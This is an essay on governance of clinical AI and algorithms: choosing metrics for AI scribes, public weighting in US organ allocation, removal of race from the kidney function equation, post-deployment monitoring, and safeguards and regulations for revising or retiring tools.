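UCSF used a modified Delphi process to choose metrics for its AI scribes. Staff collected possible measures from published research, and a panel rated each one from 1 to 9 for importance and for feasibility. Panelists could also suggest measures. Those that scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility went forward. Smaller groups then worked out which data to use, and the full panel met again to approve the final set. The listed members were AI officers, informaticists, data scientists, clinicians and researchers, with no patients or payers.

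Yazdany, Soleimani and colleagues (2025) report in *Building Trust in AI Scribes* that the process produced 14 measure concepts, which covered fairness, robustness, effects on workflow, value and clinicians' experience. Patients' experience is missing from that list, although it is part of UCSF's wider monitoring framework.

A measure that scores below the feasibility cutoff fails, however important it is. One rated 9 for importance and 4 for feasibility fails, even though one rated 7 and 5 passes. UCSF offers its measure sets on request and does not publicly list the rejected measures, but the cutoff is most likely to exclude measures of harms that hospital software doesn't record.

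Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, described one such harm at an April 2026 workshop. She and a patient had decided to stop the drug tacrolimus because of serious side effects, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." UCSF is building language models to search physicians' feedback for reports of dangerous errors. This should be much cheaper than comparing notes with recordings, but it can't find errors that physicians overlook. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) call the safety of scribes an urgent unanswered question in *AI Scribes*.

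A low feasibility rating may also reflect a small budget. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests adding a few questions about scribes to existing patient surveys. It also suggests that clinicians write their own brief version of one note in 20 before reading the AI's draft, to help reveal what the scribe leaves out. *The Patient Voice Is In* argues that suitable ways to ask patients about their diagnosis already exist, and that the bottlenecks are now hospitals' readiness and capacity. UCSF could record its most important infeasible measures and what each would cost, so that administrators have to decide whether to pay for them.

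A later meeting at the same university ended differently. In September 2025, according to *The CODEX action incubator*, 30 people from health systems, patient advocacy, industry and policy groups met to improve diagnosis. They proposed 17 measures of how scribes affect diagnosis and used a modified Delphi process to choose two: timely follow-up of abnormal results from breast and colorectal cancer screening, and patients' own reports of their diagnostic experience. Having patient advocates there may explain the second choice, but we can't be sure, because the meeting also had a different purpose from UCSF's scribe panel.

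### Public weights for donated organs

The US organ transplant system is a rare case of a large organization setting weights in public. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for matching donated organs with patients. It has been replacing fixed categories, such as whether a patient lives within a certain distance of the donor, with a single score for each patient. The score is a formula and need not involve AI, but its designers also have to combine objectives.

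*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports how 431 people compared possible criteria for allocating kidneys, two at a time. For each pair, they said which kind of patient should have priority and how strongly, from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). The method turns these comparisons into weights. For example, if someone thinks urgency is three times as important as waiting time, and waiting time is twice as important as distance, the three criteria get weights in the ratio 6:2:1, or about 67%, 22% and 11%.

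Medical urgency ranked highest, and closeness to the donor hospital ranked lowest. But 65% of participants worked at transplant hospitals and only 10% took part as patients. Most of that 10% were transplant recipients or their relatives, whose views may differ from those of people still waiting for a transplant.

The raw totals lean towards the views of hospital professionals, so Larkin also shows results that count six groups equally. This creates a different imbalance, because the general public made up only about 1% of participants and each member of the public now counts dozens of times as much as each transplant professional. In any case, the results were advisory. OPTN's kidney committee would consider them alongside its own priorities and the law, then choose which policies to model.

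That work stalled in July 2025, when the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, paused development of new scores (HRSA, *Modernization in Action*, 2025). Organizations that place organs had been skipping patients on the ranked lists, and HRSA wanted OPTN to deal with this first. OPTN was also short of money, according to Lynch's *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets* (2025).

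Lung allocation already used a score, introduced in March 2023. In November 2025, OPTN's board changed the score's weights through an emergency procedure, according to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

| Criterion | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 25% | 23.61% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25% | 23.61% |
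| Biological difficulty of finding a match | 15% | 14.17% |
| Being under 18 or a past living donor | 25% | 23.61% |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10% | 15% |

The change affects distant patients more than these weights alone would, because the board also changed how quickly points fall with distance. Under the old formulas, a patient listed at a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 2.8 points less, out of 100, than an otherwise identical patient at the donor's hospital. The gap is now 11.25 points, roughly four times as large, although the weight on distance rose by half. Anyone who negotiates over weights therefore also needs to check the formulas that convert each factor into points.

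OPTN made the change because HRSA had found that skipping patients on the list became more common after the lung score came into use. A high rank doesn't help a patient who is skipped. The board hoped that shorter distances would make the rules easier to follow.

Earlier modelling suggests that the change could also lead to more deaths. Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) reports fewer modelled deaths when efficient placement had a lower weight, and says that changing this weight had a larger effect above 10%. Valapour and colleagues also found larger reductions in waiting-list deaths when the weight was lower. In a newer study described by RT Magazine, patients who are hard to match, such as those with blood type O, lose more priority when distance counts for more. But the models could overstate the advantage of the old weights if they assumed that everyone followed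 the ranking.

The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* says the board acted despite its lung committee's unanimous opposition and without first asking for public comment. In its account, OPTN says only that the committee reviewed several options and the board approved one. According to a comment on OPTN's website, 17 patient organizations signed a letter of protest in April 2026. The new weights were in effect by May, and HRSA accepted public comments until 3 July. The change expires after 12 months unless the board makes it permanent or replaces it.

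### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A better voting rule might seem to offer a way out. But in a theorem first published in 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no rule for combining rankings has all the properties people would like. Suppose two or more people each rank at least three options. Arrow looked for a rule that turns their rankings into one consistent group ranking and meets four conditions:

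- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order for two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no such rule exists. Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Imagine that a hospital can afford only one of three tools:

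| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Scribe | Deterioration alert | Scheduling tool |
| Administrators | Scheduling tool | Scribe | Deterioration alert |
| Patients | Deterioration alert | Scheduling tool | Scribe |

Two of the three groups prefer the scribe to the alert, two prefer the alert to the scheduling tool, and two prefer the scheduling tool to the scribe. If the hospital first votes between two tools and then between the winner and the remaining tool, the remaining tool always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

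The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between only two options, although in the scribe example a vote would tie, with two groups on each side. It also doesn't apply directly to weighted scores, which use the strength of people's preferences as well as their order. Weighted scores, however, require assuming that one group's 8 means the same as another's. The theorem doesn't apply to separate scorecards either, because they don't produce a group ranking.

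Some disagreements also have a natural compromise. Suppose each of three groups has a favourite alert threshold and likes other thresholds less the further they are from it in either direction. The middle favourite will then beat any other threshold in a majority vote. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't justify letting the most powerful stakeholder decide. A hospital can choose which desirable property to give up and explain why.

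### Whose interests should come first

Patients have a strong claim to priority. They suffer the worst harms, they often can't choose the software or even the hospital, and treating them is the reason the hospital exists. Hospital staff tend to agree when researchers ask them, so a formula that gives patients a weight of 0.1 needs a strong justification.

But patients don't all want the same thing, and a patient advocate on a committee can't speak for everyone. Patients may also lack the information to judge which errors are likely or how well a treatment works.

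Clinicians see many patients and are responsible for the notes they sign. Their expertise is most useful for predicting what will happen under each option. It gives them less authority over how much pain a patient should accept for a longer life, or how much a patient should pay for a fuller note. Weimer, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes how evidence and values mix in organ allocation. Evidence can show how the weight given to a factor affects deaths on the waiting list, but people still have to decide how to trade those deaths against access for patients who are hard to match. Clinicians also have interests of their own, including income and workload. Their judgment did little to correct the care management algorithm.

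A hospital must stay solvent to treat patients, and for a small hospital that is losing money, this can decide the choice. But staying solvent requires enough money, not as much as possible. If the hospital can afford option B, administrators can't defend option A, which brings in more revenue, by appealing to survival alone. They could say that the extra revenue would pay for more nurses, which is a good argument if they commit to hiring them and someone checks that they do. Payers have a similar claim when they protect people from paying for useless care, but not when they protect only their own profits.

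The best arrangement is probably to set minimum standards for safety and solvency, then give patients' interests the most weight when choosing among the options that meet them. Clinicians would advise on the likely effects, and administrators would have to show how much money the hospital needs. Patients would not have a veto over every decision, and a budget shortfall could still rule out a tool they wanted.

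### Is participation only for show?

Organizations can invite patients to take part and then ignore them. At Advocate Health, Kramer and colleagues interviewed 34 people, including five patients and five clinicians, before the framework existed. According to Wells and colleagues, health system leaders and AI experts then took part in the design workshop. A second round of interviews, after the health system approved the framework, included leaders and developers but no patients or practising clinicians.

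The first interviews may still have had some influence on the framework. Patients and clinicians wanted clinicians to control decisions about care, and the framework classifies a tool as high risk if it acts without human review in a way that could harm a patient's health. But human oversight was also a priority across all the interviews, so the framework might have included this rule anyway.

A second conversation with patients might have shown that they wanted more scrutiny for some of the tools that now pass quickly. Wells and colleagues give administrative automation as an example of a low-risk use, although billing tools get closer scrutiny. At the same workshop where Lee spoke, Jodyn Platt of the University of Michigan cited research in which people were less comfortable with administrative uses of AI than with clinical ones.

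Stakeholder participation has influenced other projects. *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI* describes a Danish project to design a phone app that tracks the location of people with dementia. The 41 participants included people with dementia and their relatives, who helped decide which values should guide the design. In the Stanford project on advance care planning, disagreements among patients, clinicians and designers led the team to look at other ways of fitting the prediction into care.

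The number of people a hospital consults and the questions it asks them affect what it can learn. Five patients may reveal a harm that nobody had considered, but they can't show how most patients would weigh that harm against a benefit. People may also find it easier to agree on limits than on exact weights. *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* reports on six focus groups held with a total of 31 people in Germany in 2018. No group settled on a rule, but participants wanted to consider urgency and the chance of success, and to exclude sex, wealth and family responsibilities.

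A hospital can test whether its consultations matter by writing down its preferred option, the weight it gives each objective and its minimum standards beforehand, then publishing what changed and why it rejected other suggestions. One consultation that changes nothing proves little, because the participants may have liked the plan. If patients object in ten consultations and the plan stays the same every time, the hospital is probably consulting them only for show.

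## Revising objectives after deployment

A hospital may consult everyone, settle on an objective and still have good reason to change it later:

- New evidence may show harm, as when researchers found that the care management algorithm passed over sicker Black patients.
- Staff may put the system to a new use. An AI scribe that starts suggesting billing codes needs an objective about accurate bills as well as one about paperwork.
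- Payment rules may change. A hospital that moves to a fixed sum per patient has less reason to value extra visits.
- The system may have met its goal. If nearly every septic patient already gets antibiotics on time, more alerts mostly add interruptions.

The same reasons can serve as excuses. Suppose a hospital buys an AI scribe to reduce doctors' after-hours work. A year later, that work hasn't fallen but revenue has risen, and the finance director proposes judging the scribe by revenue. A useful test is whether anyone would have proposed the change if after-hours work had fallen as planned. If not, the hospital should record that the scribe failed at its first purpose, then decide whether it would buy the scribe for the second. It might still do so, but it would have to consider patients and payers, who had little reason to object to a tool for reducing paperwork but might object to one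 for raising revenue.

### Why the kidney equation included race

The equation US laboratories use to estimate kidney function went through a complete revision, including an attempt to repair past harm. It is a short formula that hardly counts as AI, but doctors use its result much as they use a risk score.

The best measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), or how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly means infusing a chemical and tracking how quickly the body clears it. Laboratories therefore estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.

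In the study behind an equation for estimating GFR published in 1999, Black participants had higher creatinine than White participants with the same measured GFR. The researchers added a term for race because it made the estimates more accurate. According to Delgado, Baweja and colleagues in *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases*, this seemed an advance at the time because the study had at least included Black patients, whereas an equation from 1976 was based on 249 White men.

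*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* notes that only 187 of the 1,628 patients in the 1999 study were Black, and that study staff assigned race themselves, probably by skin colour. A larger analysis in 2009 found a similar difference in creatinine, but the reason remained unclear. The race term raised a Black patient's estimated GFR by 21.2% in the 1999 equation and 15.9% in the 2009 one, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

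The race term in the 2009 equation could delay a Black patient's kidney transplant. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that US patients can start to build up waiting time once their GFR falls to about 20 millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. If the equation gives 18 before the race term is applied, a White patient could start waiting immediately, but a Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex would get a result of 20.9 and would have to become sicker first.

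### The challenge and the task force

Medical students pressed hospitals to drop the race term, and some kidney specialists argued against the term in journals. Yu and colleagues describe how major hospitals began to challenge it in 2020, citing delayed transplants and the implication that race is biological. That year, four members of Congress asked a federal agency to review race-based formulas across medicine. Some hospitals simply deleted the term, so a patient's estimate could depend on which laboratory did the test.

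In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced a joint task force. Its 14 unpaid members included patients. At the first meeting, the members told each other which way they leaned, and they seem to have started from different positions. Delgado and colleagues cite an article by one member, Nwamaka Eneanya, among the arguments for removing race. They cite another by Neil Powe, who co-chaired the group with Cynthia Delgado, among the warnings that removal could create new disparities. In January 2021 the task force held separate sessions for students and trainees, for health professionals and scientists, and for patients and families.

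### Accuracy and fairness

The task force identified 26 approaches and narrowed them to five. It compared the five on test availability, ease of introduction, the diversity of the people whose data were used to develop each equation, accuracy, consequences for care and research, and how well each served patients.

Researchers had meanwhile tested several equations on 4,050 people with a directly measured GFR, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median error and the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value.

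| Equation | Error, Black people | Error, others | Within 30%, Black people | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 2021, with a second blood test (cystatin C) | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

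Deleting the race term, as some hospitals had done, produced the largest error for Black people. Whether the refitted equation is fairer than the old one depends on the metric. The gap between the two groups' median errors grew from about 3 units to more than 7, but the share of reasonably accurate estimates became almost equal in the two groups.

The direction of the errors also matters, because an estimate that is too high makes the kidneys look healthier and can delay treatment or a transplant. An estimate that is too low can bring earlier care, but can also lead to an unnecessary diagnosis or rule out a drug that the patient could safely take. The 2021 equation lowered the risk of a late diagnosis for Black patients and raised it for everyone else.

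In September 2021 the task force recommended that every US laboratory switch immediately to the refitted creatinine equation, as the two societies announced in *National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology Release New Way*. It also called for wider use of cystatin C, especially to confirm results in people with or at risk of kidney disease. The equation that used both creatinine and cystatin C was more accurate, but many laboratories didn't routinely offer the cystatin C test.

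By one projection, the new creatinine equation would raise the number of Black adults classed as having chronic kidney disease from 4.56 million to 5.18 million and lower the number of non-Black adults from 25.17 million to 22.02 million. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, cites a larger projected loss of 5.51 million diagnoses among non-Black adults. Williams objects to the new equation, arguing that the old one led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black people with the same measured GFR.

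If fairness means equal treatment at equal kidney function, this is a serious objection, because the old equation's median errors differed less between racial groups. But those errors made Black patients look healthier than they were, and Black Americans develop kidney failure at nearly three times the rate of White Americans. Someone who thinks a late diagnosis is worse for a group already at higher risk could reasonably prefer the new equation, and more accurate data alone wouldn't settle that disagreement.

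### Giving back waiting time

From July 2022, OPTN, the national transplant network, required transplant hospitals to use race-neutral estimates. This did nothing for Black patients who had already joined the list late. In December 2022 its board unanimously voted to make hospitals backdate their waiting times, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. Hospitals had until 3 January 2024 to review their lists and identify everyone affected, as UNOS's *Implementation notice* sets out. (UNOS, the United Network for Organ Sharing, ran the network under a federal contract.)

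Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 Black kidney transplant candidates regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, and 51,061 years in total, according to BlackDoctor.pro's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates*. The figures come from Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues' study of 181,314 candidates of all races. The study linked the policy of restoring waiting time to 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, according to a summary by epocrates.

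The study compared transplant rates before and after the policy, so other changes during those years could account for part of the increase. Kidneys from deceased donors are also scarce, so moving some candidates up the list moves others down. The correction is meant to do this, but it means the extra transplants aren't all a net gain.

The correction also missed people. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that only 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre received extra time. Of the rest, 104 lacked the laboratory records to prove their case, 9 had died, 26 had already received a transplant and 26 had come off the list. A hospital that may need to correct a score later should therefore keep the inputs as well as the result.

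### What the kidney case shows about power

Students, patients and individual doctors controlled no laboratory's budget, yet they helped to change a national standard and win back waiting time. This is evidence against the simple claim that whoever controls the budget chooses the metrics. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) also describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools.

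But the campaigners needed powerful allies. Two professional societies convened the task force, and OPTN could order hospitals to act. The research group behind the 2009 equation also had the data needed to build its replacement. Cost probably mattered as well. The task force recommended immediate use of the change that laboratories could make with the blood test they already ran, but called for national efforts toward the more accurate option, which needed a second test. The case shows that people without budgets can win a cheap change with strong allies, but it is weaker evidence that they could win an expensive one.

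### Monitoring at Mayo Clinic

Many outside researchers studied the kidney equation, but a hospital's own model may get no such attention, so staff have to notice when something should change. Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, describe two years of this work at Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Their model, Control Tower, scores every inpatient at two hospitals on how likely they are to need palliative care, which aims to improve quality of life in serious illness. It predicts who will receive a palliative care consultation. Its trial aimed to make those consultations happen sooner, according to *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling*.

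To check the predictions, the team needed to know which patients later had a consultation. It planned to collect this information but never built the data feed because other work took priority. Instead, staff checked whether the model's scores and its 126 inputs still resembled the training data.

The checks did catch faults. For example, the number of recorded troponin tests, which detect heart damage, gradually fell because the laboratory had adopted a new code that the model didn't recognize. But the checks couldn't show whether the predictions were still right, let alone whether earlier consultations helped patients. In Stanford's framework, Mayo was monitoring system integrity and part of performance, but not impact.

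The average score also rose by 0.005% a day, which Faust and colleagues call functionally small. If they mean percentage points, that adds up to about 3.7 points over two years, which might matter when most patients score close to zero. Without data on patient outcomes, the team couldn't tell whether patients had become sicker or the model had become less accurate.

Four people took monthly turns doing routine dashboard checks, which took 5 to 10 minutes twice a week, or roughly 9 to 17 hours a year in total. Deciding how to respond was harder because one person might ignore a 5% shift in an input that another considered urgent. The team discussed such changes by email. When Mayo furloughed IT staff during the pandemic, repairs that normally took a day took up to a week.

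### Safeguards on changing a metric

Before launch, a hospital can write down its metrics, whose interests each one reflects, and what results would lead it to stop using the system. For example, it might decide to turn off an alert if, after six months, fewer than one in ten pages leads to a change in care. The most relevant evidence comes from drug trials. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 large US-funded heart disease trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance. Other things also changed over those years, so this requirement may not explain the whole difference. A hospital should share its plan with people outside the project, because a private plan is easier to rewrite than a public one.

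After launch, each change needs a dated record. Here is an invented entry for the scribe described earlier:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 1 March, first annual review |
| Change | Revenue per visit replaces after-hours work as the main test for renewal |
| Reason given | After-hours work hasn't fallen, but revenue has risen |
| Proposed by | Finance director |
| Approved by | AI committee, five votes to three |
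| Who may lose | Patients and payers, through higher bills |
| Result on the old metric | 41 minutes a day before the scribe, 40 now |
| Expires | In 12 months, unless the committee renews it |

A record of a revision makes a bad decision easier to challenge later, though it doesn't prevent one. OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) names the committee behind a change to the waiting-time policy and gives the purpose, the history and the dates of public comment, approval and effect. The record attached to the American Society of Transplantation's endorsement of the race-free equation, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*, is less helpful. A label marks the statement as for historical reference only, following a board meeting in July 2025, but gives no reason, so readers can't tell whether the society changed its mind or was just reorganizing its website.

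Reporting the old metric beside the new one for a time shows what the change would otherwise conceal. The kidney researchers could show who gained and who lost because they had applied all the equations to the same people. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes some direct evidence from a hospital system. When UW Health in Wisconsin changed a template for its AI scribe, the accuracy of diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79% to 35%. Staff noticed because they had kept measuring accuracy throughout, and they then redesigned the template and retrained users. This is only one episode, but it shows how keeping a metric the same can reveal the effect of a change elsewhere.

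The people who approve a change shouldn't gain from it, though it can be hard to find people who won't. Four members of the kidney task force had co-written the study that produced the new equation. Their expertise was valuable, and the task force published its members' financial interests, but the four still had a reason to favour their own work. At Mayo, the team that developed the model also monitored it. Neither case shows whether independent reviewers would have decided differently. A hospital could let the experts present evidence and leave the vote to others.

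An expiry date means someone has to argue for keeping a metric. OPTN's emergency weights for lung transplants, for example, lapse after 12 months unless the board acts. It is too early to say whether that deadline will lead to a real review or a routine renewal. For a safety alert, the hospital should set the deadline on the metric, not the alert, so that the alert keeps protecting patients if a meeting is missed.

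Patients and staff also need a way to force a review. A hospital could promise a written answer within 60 days if its patient council or a set number of nurses requests a review. The kidney campaign shows that outside pressure can work, but it succeeded through journals, hospitals and Congress, so we can't infer from it whether a formal route would work. Courts are a slower option. In February 2026 a judge allowed a Black veteran to proceed with a discrimination suit against UNOS over a delayed transplant (Caulder, 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*).

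### The cost of stopping

A stopping rule is useful only if the hospital can follow it. Wang and Wang reviewed 12 hospital AI deployments, mostly for paperwork, scheduling and similar tasks, and found only one with direct evidence about permanently shutting a system down. In that case, a government hospital in Southeast Asia launched a chatbot for staff in December 2023. Departments had to keep its content up to date on top of their usual work, and the hospital paid for licences, secure hosting and support. Few people used the chatbot, and it overlapped with other systems. After a cost-benefit review, the innovation team recommended closing it, management agreed, and it shut down in February 2025.

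After the NHS in England removed an AI tool for reading chest X-rays, staff described logistical burdens, but only 21.4% of those surveyed replied, and nobody reported what the removal cost. Wang and Wang suggest that contracts specify in advance who will export the data, keep the records, retrain staff and pay for the transition. They list low use, duplication, unresolved risk and rising workload as possible reasons to stop using a tool, but acknowledge that nobody has validated cutoffs for any of them.

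The work of keeping a system is easier to overlook than the work of removing it. At UCI Health in California, clinicians made 1,804 word-level edits to AI-drafted notes from 200 visits. The study didn't measure how long the edits took, and a controlled study in Germany found no significant increase in revisions with a similar tool, so the burden varies. But if hundreds of clinicians each spend a few minutes on corrections, that time may never appear in a budget, while the work of removing a system falls on a few people at once. A manager who counts only the visible work will tend to keep a tool too long.

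Wang and Wang looked for cases that involved such burdens, so their review can't show how common the burdens are. It does suggest that hospitals should record, from the first day, who does the extra work. Otherwise a hospital that wants to revise its objective two years later will have to weigh the system's known savings against a guess about the extra work it created.

### What outside rules require

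Accreditors and governments could make some of these safeguards compulsory. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance in September 2025. Under this guidance, hospitals should keep checking AI tools after deployment, check riskier ones more closely, and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, and each hospital decides which outcomes matter for each use, so a hospital could follow it without asking patients what they paid or whether they felt heard.

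From January 2025, federal transparency rules required developers of certified health record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supplied, including how they had tested them for accuracy and fairness. Developers also had to cite any evaluations of the tools' effect on illness, deaths, length of stay or other outcomes, but they could state that none were available. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed removing these requirements. Even the original requirements did not oblige hospitals to measure anything. The federal rules on insurers' denials are stricter about individual decisions, but they don't require insurers to track how patients fare after a denial.

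The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices, to keep monitoring how the systems perform in real use. A new medical purpose can bring a system under stricter rules, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned for the change in the original assessment. These rules come close to a legal check on changed objectives, but amendments in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to August 2028 for medical devices and to December 2027 for other listed uses, such as prioritizing emergency calls (Khan and Saeed, 2026, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*).

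Khan and Saeed interpret the monitoring duty as covering missed cases, false alarms, harm to patients and results for different patient groups. That would make patient safety the main concern, but the Act doesn't require evidence that a system benefits patients or makes good use of resources. A scribe that only drafts notes would probably fall outside the high-risk category, so hospitals could choose whether to measure its effects on clinicians' workload and patients' bills.
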